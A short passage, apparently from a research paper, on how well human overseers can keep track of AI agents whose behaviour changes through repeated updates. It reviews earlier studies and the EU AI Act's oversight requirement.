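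None of these studies followed people through repeated changes in an autonomous agent. Bansal and colleagues changed their program once, and it only gave advice. Fernandes and Sardinha's players had four sessions, but the agent's policy stayed the same. The EU AI Act will require people who oversee high-risk systems to notice unexpected behavior, but there is little evidence on whether they can do so when the system's normal behavior keeps changing.

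The effect of many updates is hard to predict from the effect of one. People might get better at adjusting, for example by learning to watch a system closely after each update. Or they might stop trying to keep track of it, and always trust it or always override it. Much probably depends on how often the system changes. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had 75 rounds to learn Marvin's new mistakes. With an update every ten rounds, they might never have caught up.
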